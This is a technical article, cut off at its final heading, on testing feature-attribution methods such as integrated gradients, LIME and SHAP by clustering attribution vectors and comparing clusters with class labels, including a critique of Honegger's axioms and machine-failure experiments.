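# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations by clustering them and comparing the clusters with class labels

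## What feature attributions are and why they are tested indirectly

Feature attribution explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. An attribution method gives each input feature a number that is positive if the feature pushed the output up, negative if it pushed the output down, and near zero if it made little difference. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and different methods often give different numbers for the same prediction, so users need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones. There is usually no correct answer to compare them with, so researchers test the methods indirectly. The clustering test, for example, groups many data points by their attributions and checks whether the groups match the classes in the data.

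### A small classifier

A neural classifier takes a list of numbers that describe one item and uses layers of simple units to compute a score for each class. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called a bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Terminology & Notation*, a reference page from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), defines the predicted label as the class with the highest score. The true label is the class recorded in the data, and the two differ when the model is wrong.

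For concreteness, take an invented network that judges whether a machine is about to fail. It has three input features, temperature $t$, vibration $v$ and oil pressure $p$, each measured as a distance from the plant's average. It has two hidden units and two class scores:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(t + v - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p)$$

$$\text{failing} = 1 + 2h_1 - h_2, \qquad \text{sound} = 2 - h_1 + h_2$$

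A machine with readings $(2, 1, 2)$ gives $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 2$. Its "failing" score is 3 and its "sound" score is 2, so the network predicts failure. A machine with average readings, $(0, 0, 0)$, scores 1 for "failing" and 2 for "sound", so the network predicts that it is sound.

An attribution explains one number, the target output, which here is the "failing" score of 3. Explaining the "sound" score instead would give a different attribution. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, accordingly define an attribution method as a function of the model, the input and the output class. The method returns an attribution vector, a list with one number per feature.

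Most classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities using a function called softmax, but there are two good reasons to explain the raw scores instead. First, a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores when they generated images typical of a class. Second, compressing scores into the range from 0 to 1 distorts the contributions assigned to features. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, give the example of two redundant features, either of which is enough to saturate the output. One feature alone gets a contribution of 0.5, but when both are present each gets only 0.25. When contributions are measured on the raw score, each feature gets its full 100.

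### Five ways to produce the numbers

The gradient is the oldest of the five methods here. Simonyan and colleagues take the derivative of the class score with respect to each input, which amounts to replacing the network with a linear function that matches it near that input. For the machine above, the gradient is $(2, 2, -1)$, so a small rise in temperature raises the "failing" score by twice as much. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network, but it measures sensitivity at a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can mislead, using the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is the entire reason the output is 1.

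Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives $(4, 2, -2)$. Shrikumar and colleagues describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate can be poor. Here the three numbers sum to 4, but setting all three readings to zero lowers the "failing" score by only 2, from 3 to 1. The error comes from the $-1$ inside $h_1$, which keeps that unit at zero until temperature and vibration together exceed 1. The gradient at the machine's own readings does not reflect this flat region.

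The comparison with zero brings in two ideas that the remaining methods need. A reference input is a neutral input against which a method measures each feature's effect. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes it as an uninformative input with a near-zero score, such as a black image. In the example it is the average machine. Completeness is the property that the attributions $a_i$ sum to the model's output minus its output at the reference input $x'$:

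$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

For the machine, the right-hand side is $3 - 1 = 2$, but the gradient times input attributions sum to 4, so the method is not complete. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists the method as complete only for linear models. This is slightly too strict, because the method is also complete for ReLU networks without biases, whose output grows in proportion to their input.

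Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs the flaw by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

On the way from $(0,0,0)$ to $(2,1,2)$, the unit $h_1$ is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest. The average gradient for temperature is therefore two thirds of 2, or 1.33, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 2.67. Vibration gets 1.33 and oil pressure gets $-2$, for a total of 2. Completeness holds in general because, by the chain rule, the gradients weighted by distance add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line, and the integral of that rate is the total change. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The split between features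 depends on the reference. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where each feature gets one half if the reference is $(0,0)$, but the second feature gets everything if the reference is $(1,0)$.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no gradients. It switches off random subsets of the features (deleting words from a text, greying out patches of an image), records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Versions close to the original input get more weight, and a penalty or a cap keeps the number of features small. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. A simplified version for the machine runs all eight on-off combinations, sets switched-off features to their reference values, and halves the weight for each feature switched off. The fit gives $(3.33, 1.33,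 -2)$, which sums to 2.67 instead of 2, and the linear model estimates the machine's score as 2.78 instead of 3.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

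$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the feature's average effect over every order in which the features could be added. Temperature raises the "failing" score by 2 if it is added before vibration and by 4 if it is added after, so its share is 3. Vibration adds 0 or 2, so its share is 1, and oil pressure subtracts 2 in any order. The example fills in absent features from a single reference input. SHAP itself starts from the average output over the data, so its attributions sum to the output minus that average. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight times its value minus its mean. Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the starting value, which is right only if the weighted feature means sum to zero. The exact calculation requires an evaluation for every subset of features,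 which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software estimates the attributions by sampling.

| Method | Temperature | Vibration | Oil pressure | Sum (2 if complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | −2 | 2 |
| LIME (bare version) | 3.33 | 1.33 | −2 | 2.67 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

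Completeness is a weak requirement. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy it but divide the credit differently. The vector $(0, 2, 0)$ also satisfies it, even though it gives vibration all the credit and is plainly a bad account of this network.

### Faithful or merely plausible

One row of the table could be better than another in two senses, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used for its prediction. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what people expect, whether or not it is faithful. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the real grounds of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

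Their thought experiment shows that highlights can easily help users without reflecting how the model decided. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. There is also evidence from real explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compared three kinds of text highlighting. Explanations built from pairs of text spans did best on most properties, but one measure of their faithfulness traded off against agreement with human annotators.

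Jacovi and Goldberg propose two rules for measuring faithfulness. The first is not to use human judgement of the explanations, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The second is not to use labels that people supply as the right answer. An explanation method should work on the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and such labels reflect what people think the model should have done. The second rule is a problem for the clustering test, which compares clusters with class labels.

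### Why there is no answer key

Suppose an engineer questions the $-2$ for oil pressure in the last row of the table. It means that high pressure counts as evidence against failure, but in the engineer's experience high pressure wrecks seals. Either the network has learned something false, or it treats pressure sensibly and the attribution method has misreported it. In the toy network, the formula shows that the network is at fault, because $h_2$ enters the "failing" score with a minus sign, but nobody can check a network with millions of weights by reading its formula.

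Outside evidence can sometimes show whether a strange explanation reflects the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on either subject. The model was in fact using such words, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Establishing this took a count of words in the data, and most strange explanations cannot be checked so easily.

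An explanation that looks sensible can also be wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a reassuring heat map over a photograph could be a faithful explanation of a good model or an unfaithful explanation of a flawed one, with the two errors hiding each other. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to design tests. Every experiment they could think of mixed up errors from the model, the attribution method, and the unnatural inputs that the experiment itself created. They argued from axioms instead, meaning properties such as completeness that any good method should have. Gevaert and colleagues answer that methods can satisfy the axioms and still be inaccurate. The table above provides some support for this, since it shows two complete methods disagreeing.

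Even when every weight is known, as in the toy network, there is no single correct way to split credit between temperature and vibration. They act jointly through $h_1$, and the shares of 2.67 and 1.33 are as defensible as 3 and 1. Each pair is the answer to a slightly different question about the network. Attributions therefore can't be checked against a known correct answer for two reasons. In large models nobody can follow the computation, and even someone who could would have to choose a definition of credit before marking any attribution right or wrong.

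### Proxy tests

A proxy test measures a substitute for explanation quality when quality itself cannot be observed. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual classification of evaluations, which sorts them by how much they involve people.

The most direct evaluations test explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanations, and the researcher counts their errors. These studies provide strong evidence but are expensive. A cheaper option is to give ordinary people a simplified task, for example picking the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation, or stating what would have to change for the output to change. The cheapest evaluations involve no people and compute a formal quantity in place of a human verdict.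 The clustering test is a proxy test of this kind.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluations without people most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model in question, when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. They list the question of which proxies suit which real uses as an open problem, and it remains one. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, observed that classifiers had standard performance measures but explanation methods did not. By 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues could find 362 publications with relevant metrics, which they sorted into 41 groups. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that even tests meant to measure the same property, faithfulness, can disagree. A good score on a proxy is therefore evidence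 of a good explanation only to the extent that there is a sound argument connecting the proxy to quality.

### Clustering in brief

Clustering sorts data points into groups without using labels, so that points in the same group lie close together. In the clustering test, the points are attribution vectors, so two machines land in the same cluster if the method gives them similar attributions, even if their sensor readings differ. A simple example uses only the temperature attributions of five machines, which are 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.7, and aims to sort them into two clusters.

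The k-means algorithm needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances from points to their centres or leaves it unchanged. For the points 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.7, starting centres at 0 and 4.7 lead to the clusters {0, 1, 2.1} and {3.3, 4.7}, with a sum of 3.19. Starting centres at 0 and 1 lead to {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.7}, with a sum of 3.89. The second result is worse, but further rounds can't improve it, so people usually run k-means from many starting positions and keep the best result.

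Hierarchical clustering, in its usual bottom-up form, begins with every point as its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until one remains. The record of merges forms a tree, and cutting the tree at the right height gives any desired number of clusters. The result depends on the linkage, the rule for measuring how close two clusters are.

Single linkage defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their nearest members. On the five machines it merges 0 with 1, then adds 2.1, then 3.3, because each new point is near the last one added. It ends with {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3} and {4.7}. This chaining lets single linkage follow long or curved groups, but a few stray points between two real groups can join them, and an outlier often ends up in its own cluster. Ward linkage merges the two clusters that least increase the sum of squared distances to the cluster means,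 which tends to produce compact groups. It ends with {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.7}. Ward linkage uses the same criterion as k-means but never undoes a merge, and here it produces the poorer of the two k-means results.

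## How the clustering test was first set out and what it found

The clustering test began as a way of exploring data. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, trained a model on census records to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The model used 2,000 boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. They drew each person's attributions as a strip of red and blue bars and placed people with similar attributions side by side. The picture showed marital status as the strongest predictor of income, which suggested that many people had reported a joint income instead of their own.

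### Supervised clustering

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, named this procedure supervised clustering. The clustering algorithm still uses no labels, but its input comes from a model trained on them. Lundberg and Lee proposed the procedure to solve the old clustering problem of how to weigh features against each other. A distance that adds up differences in dollars, years and metres depends on the choice of units, and even in equal units some features matter more than others. Attributions all have the units of the model's output, so a difference of 1 means the same for every feature. Changes in a feature affect the clusters only if they affect the output.

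They also used supervised clustering to compare SHAP with the Saabas attribution method, which the boosted-tree package XGBoost used at the time to explain single predictions. The Saabas method follows an input down each tree and credits the feature at every split with the resulting change in the expected output. This amounts to adding the features in one fixed order, whereas SHAP averages over all orders.

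*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the difference with a tree that estimates disease risk from fever and cough. The risk is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so the average risk is 20 if the four combinations are equally common. The tree splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, fever raises the expected risk from 20 to 40 and cough raises it to 80, so the Saabas method gives fever 20 and cough 40. In a second tree, a cough adds another 10 to anyone's risk, and the first split is on cough. The expected risk for the same patient goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough receives less credit than in the first tree even though it has a larger effect. SHAP gives the two symptoms 30 each in the first tree, and gives cough 35 and fever 30 in the second.

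The 2017 comparison on real data used 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study. An XGBoost model with 300 trees predicted each participant's score on a cognitive test from the activity of 200 groups of genes. Lundberg and Lee explained every prediction with both methods, ran hierarchical clustering on each set of attribution vectors, and measured how much of the variation in the cognitive scores the clusters accounted for:

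$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y_{k(i)})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a participant's score, $\bar y_{k(i)}$ is the mean score in that participant's cluster, and $\bar y$ is the overall mean. Suppose four participants score 1, 2, 8 and 9. The clusters {1, 2} and {8, 9} give an $R^2$ of 0.98, while {1, 8} and {2, 9} give 0.02. $R^2$ is 1 when each participant is in a separate cluster and 0 when all are in the same one, so the better clustering keeps $R^2$ high for longer as the clusters merge.

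Clustering the raw gene data did no better than random grouping. Clustering the Saabas attributions did much better, and clustering the SHAP attributions did better still. Beating the raw data is only weak evidence of explanation quality, because the attributions, unlike the raw data, came from a model trained to predict the score the clusters were compared with. The comparison between SHAP and Saabas is fairer, since both explained the same model.

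In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,000 people from the census data, where the clusters were subgroups with similar reasons for their predicted incomes. They also measured $R^2$ against the model's output instead of the recorded outcome, on the premise that good attributions should group people with similar outputs. This is an improvement because an explanation should account for what the model does even when the model is wrong. SHAP beat Saabas on the census data, and by a wider margin on Alzheimer's data.

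Still, a high $R^2$ alone is weak evidence that the attributions are correct, because both methods satisfy completeness, which means that a person's attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for that person and its baseline output. Two people with nearly identical vectors must therefore have nearly identical outputs, whether or not the method divides that difference correctly among the features. A method that assigned the whole difference to one arbitrary feature would get close to the highest possible $R^2$, since clustering its vectors would amount to clustering the outputs.

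### Honegger's three axioms

In his 2018 master's thesis, Honegger asks more directly which of two attribution methods is better. He proposes three requirements, which he calls axioms. Here $x_a$ is an object, such as a machine with its sensor readings, $e_a$ is its attribution vector, and $d$ is distance.

Identity requires identical objects to have identical explanations:

$$d(x_a, x_b) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d(e_a, e_b) = 0$$

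Separability requires different objects to have different explanations:

$$d(x_a, x_b) \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d(e_a, e_b) > 0$$

Honegger requires separability only when the model needs all its features. If a fraud detector does not use the weather, for example, two payments that differ only in the weather should get the same explanation.

The stability axiom requires similar objects to have similar explanations, and its definition depends on the task. For a model that predicts a number, such as a house price, Honegger ranks all other houses by their distance from a given house, ranks their explanations by distance from that house's explanation, and computes Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other, and any value above zero satisfies the axiom.

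For a classifier, stability becomes the clustering test:

$$p(x_a) = \lambda_i = p(x_b) \;\Rightarrow\; c(e_a) = c_i = c(e_b)$$

Here $p$ gives the predicted class, $c$ gives the cluster of an explanation, and $c_i$ is the cluster for class $\lambda_i$. In words, if the model assigns two objects to the same class, their explanations must fall in that class's cluster. Honegger reasons that members of a cluster resemble each other, so explanations in the same cluster must be similar.

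This formula treats objects as similar if they share a predicted class, whereas the house-price version used the distances between them. DFKI's catalogue of evaluation metrics therefore lists Honegger among those who restrict "similar instances" to instances with the same predicted label. Using predicted labels also lets the test cover the model's mistakes, as Jacovi and Goldberg require.

To score the result, Honegger uses the Jaccard similarity, which Paul Jaccard introduced in 1901 to compare the plants of different alpine regions. It divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of items in either:

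$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ contains the objects that the model assigns to one class, and $B$ contains the objects whose explanations are in that class's cluster. If the model assigns ten machines to a class and the cluster holds nine of them and nothing else, the Jaccard similarity is 9/10. If the cluster also holds five machines from other classes, the score falls to 9/15. The score is therefore lower both when the cluster lacks members of the class and when it includes objects from other classes. Other agreement scores weight these errors differently.

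### The machine-failure experiment

Honegger compared LIME with SHAP on two datasets. On 5,355 house prices, SHAP did better on all three axioms. For stability, its mean rank correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.49 for LIME.

The classification data came from hourly measurements of a hundred machines over a year. Each row had 19 features, including voltage, rotation, pressure, vibration, recent error messages and the machine's age. The models had to predict either no failure or the failure of one of four components. Honegger trained an XGBoost model and a neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. He tested the XGBoost model on 218,115 rows. For the network he used only 5,456 rows, sampled to keep the class proportions, because the general-purpose version of SHAP needed more than five minutes per explanation. Computing these explanations took over two weeks on three virtual machines.

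The overall stability figures were close. On XGBoost, LIME satisfied the axiom in 99.92% of cases and SHAP in 99.85%. On the network, LIME reached 99.52% and SHAP 99.96%. The Jaccard similarities for the separate classes show much larger differences:

| Predicted class | XGBoost, k-means: LIME | XGBoost, k-means: SHAP | Network, k-means: LIME | Network, k-means: SHAP | Network, Ward: LIME | Network, Ward: SHAP |
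|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 | 0.9974 | 0.9998 |
| Component 1 | 0.9252 | 0.9296 | 0.7368 | 0.9697 | 0.5952 | 0.9697 |
| Component 2 | 0.9270 | 0.9579 | 0.9333 | 1.0000 | 0.8913 | 1.0000 |
| Component 3 | 0.9736 | 0.9929 | 0.9375 | 1.0000 | 0.5306 | 1.0000 |
| Component 4 | 0.9092 | 1.0000 | 0.7826 | 1.0000 | 0.7727 | 1.0000 |

SHAP scores higher for every type of failure, under both models and both clustering algorithms. Honegger concludes that SHAP's explanations are more consistent and therefore better. The procedure has three weaknesses that matter for this conclusion, and they affect some of the numbers more than others.

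### One class dominates the totals

The dataset codes four types of machine failure as 1 to 4 and everything else as 0. The average code is 0.05, so failures make up at most about 5% of the rows, and a clustering can get every one of them wrong and still have a high overall score.

The network results allow a more exact calculation, because the scores are rounded fractions of small whole numbers. For example, SHAP's 0.9697 for component 1 is 32/33. Working back from these fractions gives roughly 130 predicted failures among the 5,456 rows. If a method's explanations all fell into one cluster, nearly 98% of them would therefore still count as correctly clustered. LIME's 99.52% is only about two percentage points above that baseline.

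Honegger attributes LIME's higher total on XGBoost to its slightly better score on the majority class, and he argues that high stability on every class matters more. That is a good reason to ignore the totals and read only the scores for each class.

The totals also seem to count each misplaced explanation twice, once for the class it belongs to and once for the class it was grouped with. SHAP's scores on the network imply a single explanation misplaced between "no failure" and component 1, but the thesis records two violations. Counting LIME's k-means errors the same way gives 26 violations, which matches the published number. LIME's Ward errors would give 64, and a total of 98.8% instead of 99.52%. The published total therefore appears to come from k-means, although Honegger presents Ward clustering as the main method for the network and k-means as a sanity check.

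### The labels helped to place the clusters

Honegger started the k-means algorithm from the average attribution vector of each class instead of from randomly chosen centres. This makes the algorithm faster and more repeatable, and it determines which cluster corresponds to which class. But it also means that the algorithm doesn't find the clusters independently of the class labels they are then compared with.

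The five temperature attributions from the previous section, 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.7, show how much this can matter. Suppose the first two machines belong to one class and the other three to another. The class averages are 0.5 and 3.37. Every point is already nearest to its own class average, so k-means stops at once and the Jaccard similarity is a perfect 1 for both classes. If the third machine belongs to the first class instead, the averages become 1.03 and 4, every point is again nearest to its own class average, and the score is again perfect. The same attributions therefore get a perfect score with two incompatible sets of labels.

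Ward clustering needs no starting centres, so it offers a partial check on whether label-based starting centres improved the k-means scores. SHAP's scores on the network are identical under both methods, so its good result there did not depend on the labels. Under Ward, LIME's score falls from 0.94 to 0.53 for component 3 and from 0.74 to 0.60 for component 1. This may be partly because Ward clustering gets no help from the labels and partly because it cannot undo a bad merge. Honegger takes this drop as further evidence that SHAP is more stable. The XGBoost scores could not be checked this way because the dataset was too large for hierarchical clustering, so they all come from k-means with label-based starting centres.

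### The planned algorithm failed

Honegger originally preferred single linkage, citing a mathematical guarantee that it finds an optimal solution, leaving ties aside. That guarantee covers only the single-linkage criterion, not whether the clusters match any classes. On the network's explanations, the algorithm produced four clusters of one explanation each and one cluster with all the rest, which Honegger attributed to chaining.

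He then switched to Ward linkage and reported that it gave better clusters according to the Calinski-Harabasz score, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. The score does not use the class labels, so he was not simply picking the algorithm whose clusters best matched the classes. But compact clusters score higher, and Ward linkage is designed to produce them.

If he had kept single linkage, component 1 could have scored at most about 0.03, because its cluster would have held only one explanation out of more than thirty. The same SHAP vectors score 0.97 with Ward linkage. An agreement score therefore depends on both the attributions and the clustering algorithm, and a low score may result from either.

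SHAP's Ward scores on the network are the strongest result in the thesis because they are close to perfect, come from separate classes and do not rely on label-based starting centres. They show that the network's predicted failure types have clearly distinct SHAP vectors. Lundberg and Lee had clustered the raw data for comparison, but Honegger's tables compare only LIME with SHAP, so they don't show how much of that distinctness was already present in the sensor readings.

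### From consistency to accuracy

When Honegger introduces the axioms, he calls them necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. A method could satisfy all three and still produce explanations that users cannot understand. After the experiments, he goes further and writes that high scores also indicate higher accuracy. He argues that a method that violates identity cannot be accurate.

Even if that is true, it would show only that accurate methods satisfy identity, and an inaccurate method could satisfy it too. For example, a method could return a machine's own sensor readings as its "attributions", after adding a million times the number of the predicted class to the first entry. Identical machines would get identical vectors, different machines would get different ones, and the classes would form perfectly separate clusters under any of the algorithms above. This method would outscore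 SHAP, although it would not show which readings led to the prediction.

The axioms may also not be necessary. If a network predicts that one machine will fail because it is hot and another because it vibrates, accurate explanations of the two predictions should differ and may well fall into different clusters. This would violate the stability axiom, although researchers using supervised clustering treated such subgroups as discoveries.

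The identity axiom is also too strict because it treats even a tiny change in an explanation as a complete failure. LIME fits its linear model to random samples, so its numbers can change slightly between runs, but a randomised estimate can still be close to the right value every time. Honegger considers the axiom violated, without needing any measurement, if the user must fix the random seed to get a repeatable answer. LIME therefore scored 0% on every dataset. The DFKI catalogue groups Honegger's measure with others that compare repeated runs, several of which measure how much the explanations vary instead of only checking whether they are identical.

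As outside evidence for the framework, Honegger cites its agreement with a user study by Lundberg and Lee, whose original SHAP paper reports that SHAP is more consistent with human intuition than earlier methods. The framework ranked only two methods, so a random ranking would have had a 50% chance of agreeing. Agreement with intuition is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. Honegger lists the small number of methods and datasets among the limitations and says that full validation would require an experiment with people.

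### Later uses of the axioms

Elshawi, Sherif and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretability in healthcare a comparative study of local machine learning interpretability techniques*, applied the identity, separability and stability axioms to health data. They compared LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which explains predictions with if-then rules. They added measures of similarity, execution time, and whether the explanations helped participants detect bias. SHAP did best on the bias test, which is closer to a practical use of explanations than any of the axioms.

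The sequel by ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues (2021), *Interpretability in healthcare*, extended the comparison to six methods and added a measure of trust. No method was best on every measure. MAPLE, one of the newly added methods, had the highest identity scores, LIME was best on separability, and Anchors was best on trust. The separability result reverses Honegger's finding on XGBoost, where LIME produced 22,163 duplicate explanations and SHAP produced 312. The speed results also reversed, as SHAP was the fastest method on average in the health studies but took minutes per explanation on Honegger's network, where LIME took seconds.

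Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, also studied machine maintenance, but their model predicted a number, the remaining life of an aircraft engine. They therefore used the rank-correlation version of stability, which involves no clusters or classes. They tested five attribution methods on 256 samples, each with 20 sensor series of 160 time steps. They also added five measures to Honegger's three. Most of these measures track how prediction errors change when features are removed.

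Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the gradients at one layer of a convolutional network, had the highest stability, at 0.65, but Solís-Martín and colleagues searched over layers and settings and reported the version that scored best on their measures. The results for LIME and SHAP also depended heavily on what replaced a switched-off stretch of the signal. LIME's stability was 0.55 with zeros and at most 0.13 with random noise, while SHAP's was 0.23 with zeros and at most 0.04 with random noise. LIME beat SHAP under all five replacements, the opposite of Honegger's result on house prices.

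The identity scores changed with the same setting. Both methods scored a perfect 1 when the replacement was a constant zero or one, and close to 0 when it was random noise or the segment's mean. Honegger had treated failing identity as LIME's main weakness and satisfying it as a strength of SHAP, but in the engine study either method could pass or fail depending on how the user configured it.

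## Running the test: the choices at each step

Honegger had to switch clustering algorithms to get usable clusters, but the algorithm is only one of the choices that can change the result. Before clustering, the researcher has to decide which data points to use, which output to explain, how to scale the attribution vectors and how to measure the distance between them. After clustering, the researcher has to choose the labels and the agreement score. The researcher should make all these choices before computing any scores, because someone who tries many combinations and reports the best one will overstate the agreement.

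### The model and the data points

The points should come from data the model was not trained on. A network can memorise individual training points. For example, it may fit one mislabelled machine using an odd combination of readings, and the attribution for that machine then reflects that combination. The model is also more accurate on its training points than on new data, which raises agreement with the true labels for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

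When data are scarce, cross-validation provides held-out attributions for every point. In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Lin and Fukuyama (2025) divided their data into parts and explained each part with a model trained on the others. They repeated this with new divisions and averaged the SHAP values. This worked for finding subgroups of patients, which was their goal, but it is less suited to testing explanations because the averaged values don't correspond to any single model.

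It is safer to explain one trained model throughout the test, because equally accurate models can have different explanations. If a researcher pooled attributions from several models, the clusters could reflect the models instead of the classes. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models differed only in how the data were split and in the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in mean accuracy by 0.21 percentage points. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 of 100 splits for strongly regularised models, and in none for weakly regularised models. Repeating the whole test on other trained models, one at a time, shows how much the score varies.

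### The target output

In the clustering test, explaining the score of each point's predicted class makes the attribution vectors hard to compare, because points with different predicted classes get explanations of different outputs. That score is otherwise the obvious target, since people usually want to know why a model chose the class it did.

The toy network's failing machine has readings $(2, 1, 2)$. A second machine, which the network predicts to be sound, has readings $(0, 0, 2)$. Both have an oil pressure of 2, which lowers the "failing" score by 2 and raises the "sound" score by 2. Explaining each machine's predicted class gives Shapley values of $(3, 1, -2)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$. The pressure attribution changes sign only because the target output changed. Explaining the "failing" score for both machines gives $(3, 1, -2)$ and $(0, 0, -2)$, which differ only in temperature and vibration,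 the two readings that differ between the machines. Explaining the predicted class therefore causes label leakage, because it separates the vectors by class even where a feature has the same effect on the network's scores.

Explaining the score for one fixed class works well when there are only two classes. It works less well with ten digits, because the score for "3" may contain little information about what distinguishes a 1 from a 7. Lin and Fukuyama compute SHAP values for every class and join them end to end, so that $p$ features and $k$ classes give a vector of $pk$ numbers. The same outputs are then explained for every point, but the vectors are long. With ten digits and images of 28 by 28 pixels, each vector has 7,840 entries.

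A third option is to explain the difference between two scores. For gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, this attribution is the first score's attribution minus the second's. The failing machine's vector for "failing" minus "sound" is $(3, 1, -2) - (-1.5, -0.5, 2) = (4.5, 1.5, -4)$.

Differences help most when classes resemble each other. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, examined heat maps from a classifier of bird species. They picked images for which the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1. The maps for the top two species looked much alike and differed mostly in intensity, but when the explanation contrasted each species with its rivals, the two maps became almost complementary. The contrast they used subtracts from the attribution $\phi^t$ for class $t$ a weighted average of the attributions for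 the other classes:

$$\phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{y_k}}$$

Here $y_s$ is the raw score of class $s$, so the strongest rivals count most. The same contrast appears in the gradient of the softmax probability $p_t$, which differentiation gives as

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla y_s\Big)$$

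This is a point in favour of explaining probabilities, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that their gradients best capture an input's effect on a class. For clustering, however, the factor $p_t(1 - p_t)$ shrinks the vectors of the most confident predictions, because it falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99. These vectors end up close together near zero whatever their class. Contrasting the raw scores avoids the shrinkage. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which of the two outputs was explained, but studies often leave this unclear, according to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024).

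### Signs and scale

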